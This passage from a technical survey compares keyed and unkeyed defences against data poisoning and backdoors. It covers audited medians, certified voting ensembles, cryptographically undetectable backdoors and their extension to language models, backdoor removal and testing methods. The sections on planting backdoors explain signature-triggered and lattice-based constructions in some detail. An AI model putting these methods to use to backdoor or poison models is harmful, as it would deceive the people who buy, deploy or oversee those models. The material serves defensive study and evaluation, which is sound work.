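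| Values replaced | Chance that a secret audit of 60 misses them all | Largest shift in the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 0.03 |
| 50 | 4% | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.15% | 0.25 |
| 500 | below 10⁻¹⁸ | unlimited |

The two defences work well together because the audit is weak against a few false values, which barely move the median. Suppose the defender discards the whole dataset if the audit finds a single false value. The attacker then gets the largest average shift, counting failed attempts as zero, by replacing about 16 values. All 16 escape the audit 37% of the time and move the median by 0.04, so the average shift is about 0.015, less than half the median's ordinary sampling error.

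A clean audit is also strong evidence that the attacker controls well under half of the values. The median is useful only under that condition, and the defender can't confirm it by computing a median. If the audit's key leaks beforehand, the attacker can replace all 940 values that the technician won't check, which makes the median fail too. The median still works after a leak only if something else limits the attacker, such as having access to just 50 of the sensors.

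*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested about 700 combinations of 11 machine learning defences and found that some defences interfered with others, depending on where in the pipeline each one ran and in what order. A defender who plans to combine a keyed and an unkeyed defence should therefore test them together.

### Certificates against poisoned training data

A neural network has no simple equivalent of the median, but a defence can take a vote across many networks. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each part, and returns the label that gets the most votes. A hash of each record determines its part, so adding or removing a record changes only one part and therefore at most one vote.

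If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the attacker can't change the result by adding or removing up to

(n₁ − n₂)/2

records, rounded down. (The defender first subtracts one from the gap if a tie would go to the runner-up.) This number is a certificate, a proven lower limit on what an attack must change. Suppose 30 of 50 models vote "cat", 11 vote "dog" and nine vote for other labels. The gap is 19, so the certificate is nine. Even if nine models switch from "cat" to "dog", "cat" still wins by 21 to 20. Replacing a record counts as two changes, because it removes one record and adds another.

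Levine and Feizi's hash for images is the sum of the pixel values, which anyone can compute. If 30 models vote "cat", an attacker can use the hash to send one poisoned image to each of ten of them, but the certificate already allows for this. With a secret hash, the ten images would land at random and reach only five or six of the 30 models on average. This would make the attack harder, but the defender could count the extra protection only by relying on the key.

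The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, 50 models voting together were 70% accurate on clean data, and at least half of the test images kept a correct label under any nine changes to the training data (a median certificate of nine). With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the median certificate fell to five. MNIST's handwritten digits are much easier to learn. With 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images, accuracy was 93% and the median certificate was 509.

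In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) raise the certificates by using votes that ordinary counting ignores. After the first vote, every model chooses between the top two labels. If seven of the nine models that voted for other labels prefer "cat" to "dog", "cat" leads by 37 to 13, and the attacker has to change at least 12 votes in the run-off instead of ten. The attacker could also try to get a different label into the run-off, so the certificate is based on whichever route requires the fewest changes.

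The best version trains 32 models on each of 50 parts. On CIFAR-10, it certified a correct label for 66% of test images under any five changes to the training set and for 48% under any 20. The previous best method, with similar training compute, certified 61% and 20%. Twenty changes are only 0.04% of the training set, far below the share of bad values that a median can tolerate.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a reason for such low limits. The conjecture is that if a learner needs n clean records to predict correctly, a training set of N records can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. A task that needs 1,000 clean records would then tolerate a few dozen poisoned ones among 50,000. If the conjecture is true, voting among separately trained models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from their data as efficiently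 as possible.

Defenders can certify robustness to more changes when the attacker can change only labels. In Levine and Feizi's method, every model learns general features from all the images without their labels, and uses labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this tolerated 392 changed labels for at least half the CIFAR-10 test images, with 89% accuracy on clean data. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues also calculate how many labels an attacker must change to switch each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough (*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, 2026). On CIFAR-10, the median number of label changes they certified with ten models was up to 26.5% higher than the older method achieved with 1,000. Their main experiments used idealised networks with infinitely many units per layer, for which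 the calculation is exact.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe voting among separate models as the state of the art against general poisoning, but some data are too sparse to divide into many parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers networks of linked records, where an attacker can change both labels and links. Voting could use only about ten parts of the data there, and it gave almost no useful certificate against even a single change.

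*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that these certificates also cover backdoors, as long as the attacker needs poisoned training data to plant them. The certificates don't help a company that buys a finished model.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that detecting a backdoor in a purchased model can be impossible when the model's maker holds a secret key. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval, while the classifier passes all the bank's tests.

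The first construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. The company adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature. When the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Only the company has the private key needed to sign, and a random input almost never contains a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original.

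This protection applies when someone can only query the model. Someone who reads its code or weights still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but may notice that the model contains a signature check, which would be enough reason to reject it.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer. The classifier's answer is the sign of

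Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ·x is a weighted sum of the input's features. Honest training draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a normal distribution and learns only the outer weights wᵢ. The malicious company draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret vector s. Adding s to an input shifts every gᵢ·x by close to half a cycle of the cosine, which reverses the sign of every term and so reverses the answer.

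Telling the altered weights from unaltered ones would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is as hard as certain lattice problems. The proof assumes that no efficient method can solve these lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

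The lattice backdoor has its own key management problem, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract the two versions to get s, then use it on any other application. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because a signature is valid only for its own message. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes an implementation of the lattice backdoor and examines whether an attacker could build one with ordinary numerical software.

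These results don't contradict *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, because Kaneko's lemma covers secrets that enter a model only through its training labels, and here the secret enters through the model's code or the random numbers used in training.

### Backdoors in deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models. Its method scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) consider this approach far from practical, partly because honest models would also have to contain scrambled programs.

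Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor is a secret vector z. Adding z to any input changes the input greatly but the network's output hardly at all, so someone who knows z could use it to hide something from a detector.

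Clean and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m numbers, the difference between the two distributions is on the order of √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a hundredfold compression, this is roughly 0.1, so the best possible inspector would guess correctly about 55% of the time.

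Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 lattice backdoor, an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. An undetectable backdoor therefore doesn't necessarily give its owner any extra power. For their own construction, they prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient attacker without z can find pairs of inputs whose outputs are as close as those z gives.

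A model's maker can also use the same secret legitimately, to prove ownership by revealing z. Anyone can check the proof with two queries to the model. The basic version works only once, because z is then public.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank could try to prevent a backdoor by requiring a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training program. In the lattice construction, however, the company can run that program correctly on the agreed data and tamper only with the program's random numbers. The bank would therefore have to supply those numbers itself or generate them jointly with the company. It would also need to know which program to run, and it doesn't if it hired the company for its expertise.

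Training the model further may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a malicious company can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and doesn't change under ordinary gradient training. The bank might notice that training had no effect, but noticing wouldn't remove the backdoor. Randomised smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the added noise is much larger than the change that triggers it, but a company that expects this can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change.

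Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose removing backdoors without looking for them. Suppose the correct answers follow a straight line, y = 2x + 1, and a model is right almost everywhere but gives 100 at x = 3, where its maker planted a false answer. To find the answer at 3, the user queries the model at two other points chosen at random, say 5 and 7, and gets 11 and 15. The line through these points gives the correct value of 7 at x = 3.

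When the input has more features, the user picks two random points on a line through it, chosen so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed region. The model's maker can corrupt only a small share of that region without spoiling the model's measured accuracy, so the model will probably answer well at both points. The user repeats this several times and takes the median of the results. The defence works even if the maker knows the whole method, because the user draws the points after the model is made.

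Smoothing, by contrast, queries the model only near the input of interest, and the maker may have corrupted that entire neighbourhood.

The guarantee holds regardless of who made the model, and the user can check the model's average accuracy with a few labelled examples. But it requires the correct answers to have a simple structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions for answers close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a type of function that includes shallow decision trees. Errors can also grow with the number of features. In the basic linear version with 100 features, the model must be accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs for the corrected answer to be accurate to within 1. A later version reduces this growth if the errors in the true labels are random rather than malicious. Nobody has shown that the answers of an image classifier or a language model have the structure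 these proofs require.

### Choosing between them

| Criterion | Fresh key | Persistent key | Unkeyed statistical defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may know | Everything except the key, until the data arrive | Everything except the key, for as long as the check is in use | Everything except later random draws |
| Kind of guarantee | A small chance of missing any bad input, if the check is sound | Proofs for tags and some filters, mostly experiments for trained models | Proven limits for medians and certificates, only experiments for adversarial training |
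| Effect of disclosure | None after the check, total failure before it for a random audit | Protection falls to the unkeyed level, or below it | None |
| Accuracy cost | None for a random audit | Varies: about three points for shuffled 4-by-4 blocks on CIFAR-10, more if the key removes useful features | Varies: about 57% more data for a median, about 25 points for voting on CIFAR-10 |
| Upkeep | A new key for every check | Guarding the key, limiting answers and sometimes retraining | No key to manage |
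| Can outsiders verify the check? | Yes, once the defender reveals the key | Not without the key or the key holder's help | Yes |

Outsiders who verify a fresh key may also want to know that the defender didn't choose it to favour someone. The defender can publish the SHA-256 hash of a random 256-bit key before the data arrive and reveal the key after the check. The hash stops the defender from switching keys later, without helping anyone predict which records the key will select.

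A fresh key suits inspections that are impractical to apply to everything, if the attacker can't change the data after the defender draws the key. A persistent key suits hash tables and compact filters, where a pseudorandom function provides the defence and the answers leak little about the key. It also suits watermarking, because choosing the key at random supplies a null distribution that ordinary writing lacks. For trained detectors, the case for a persistent key is strongest when the attacker loses something with every attempt, as in website defacement.

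Unkeyed defences are better when attackers have the model's weights or can query it without limit, and also when the people affected by a decision need to check it themselves. Before adding a key, a defender should compare the keyed check with the best public alternative, since the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the attacks that the secret polynomials were meant to stop.

### How to test a keyed defence

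An evaluator should first establish how many keys behave differently and what the attacker can observe, then test the defence with many independently drawn keys. If one fixed attack fails under all of 100 random keys, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it passes under fewer than 3% of all possible keys. This result covers only that attack, so the evaluator should also search for inputs that pass under most keys.

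Next, the attacker should get as many answers from the real system as a user could, including scores if the system reports them. The evaluator should record how the attack's success rate grows with the number of queries, because that shows how often the defender needs to change the key.

In at least one test, the evaluator should give the attacker the key, the code and any trained weights, to measure how much protection would remain after a leak. The evaluator should also run equally strong attacks on the same system without a key. If the disclosed version does worse, as Anagram did once attackers knew its mask, a leak would leave the defender worse off than if the system had never had a key. If the key is fresh, the evaluator should disclose it after the data arrive in one test, which should make no difference, and before they arrive in another, to measure how much a mistake in timing would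 weaken the defence.

A defender can use the separate scores to weigh the risk of a leak. Suppose a keyed classifier is 80% accurate against the best attackers without the key and 5% accurate against those who have it, while an unkeyed classifier is 50% accurate against both. The keyed classifier is better on average if the chance of a leak is below 40%. But the average may be the wrong measure for a system such as a car's vision, because a leak would simultaneously expose every car that shares the key, and the manufacturer might not find out until the attacks began.
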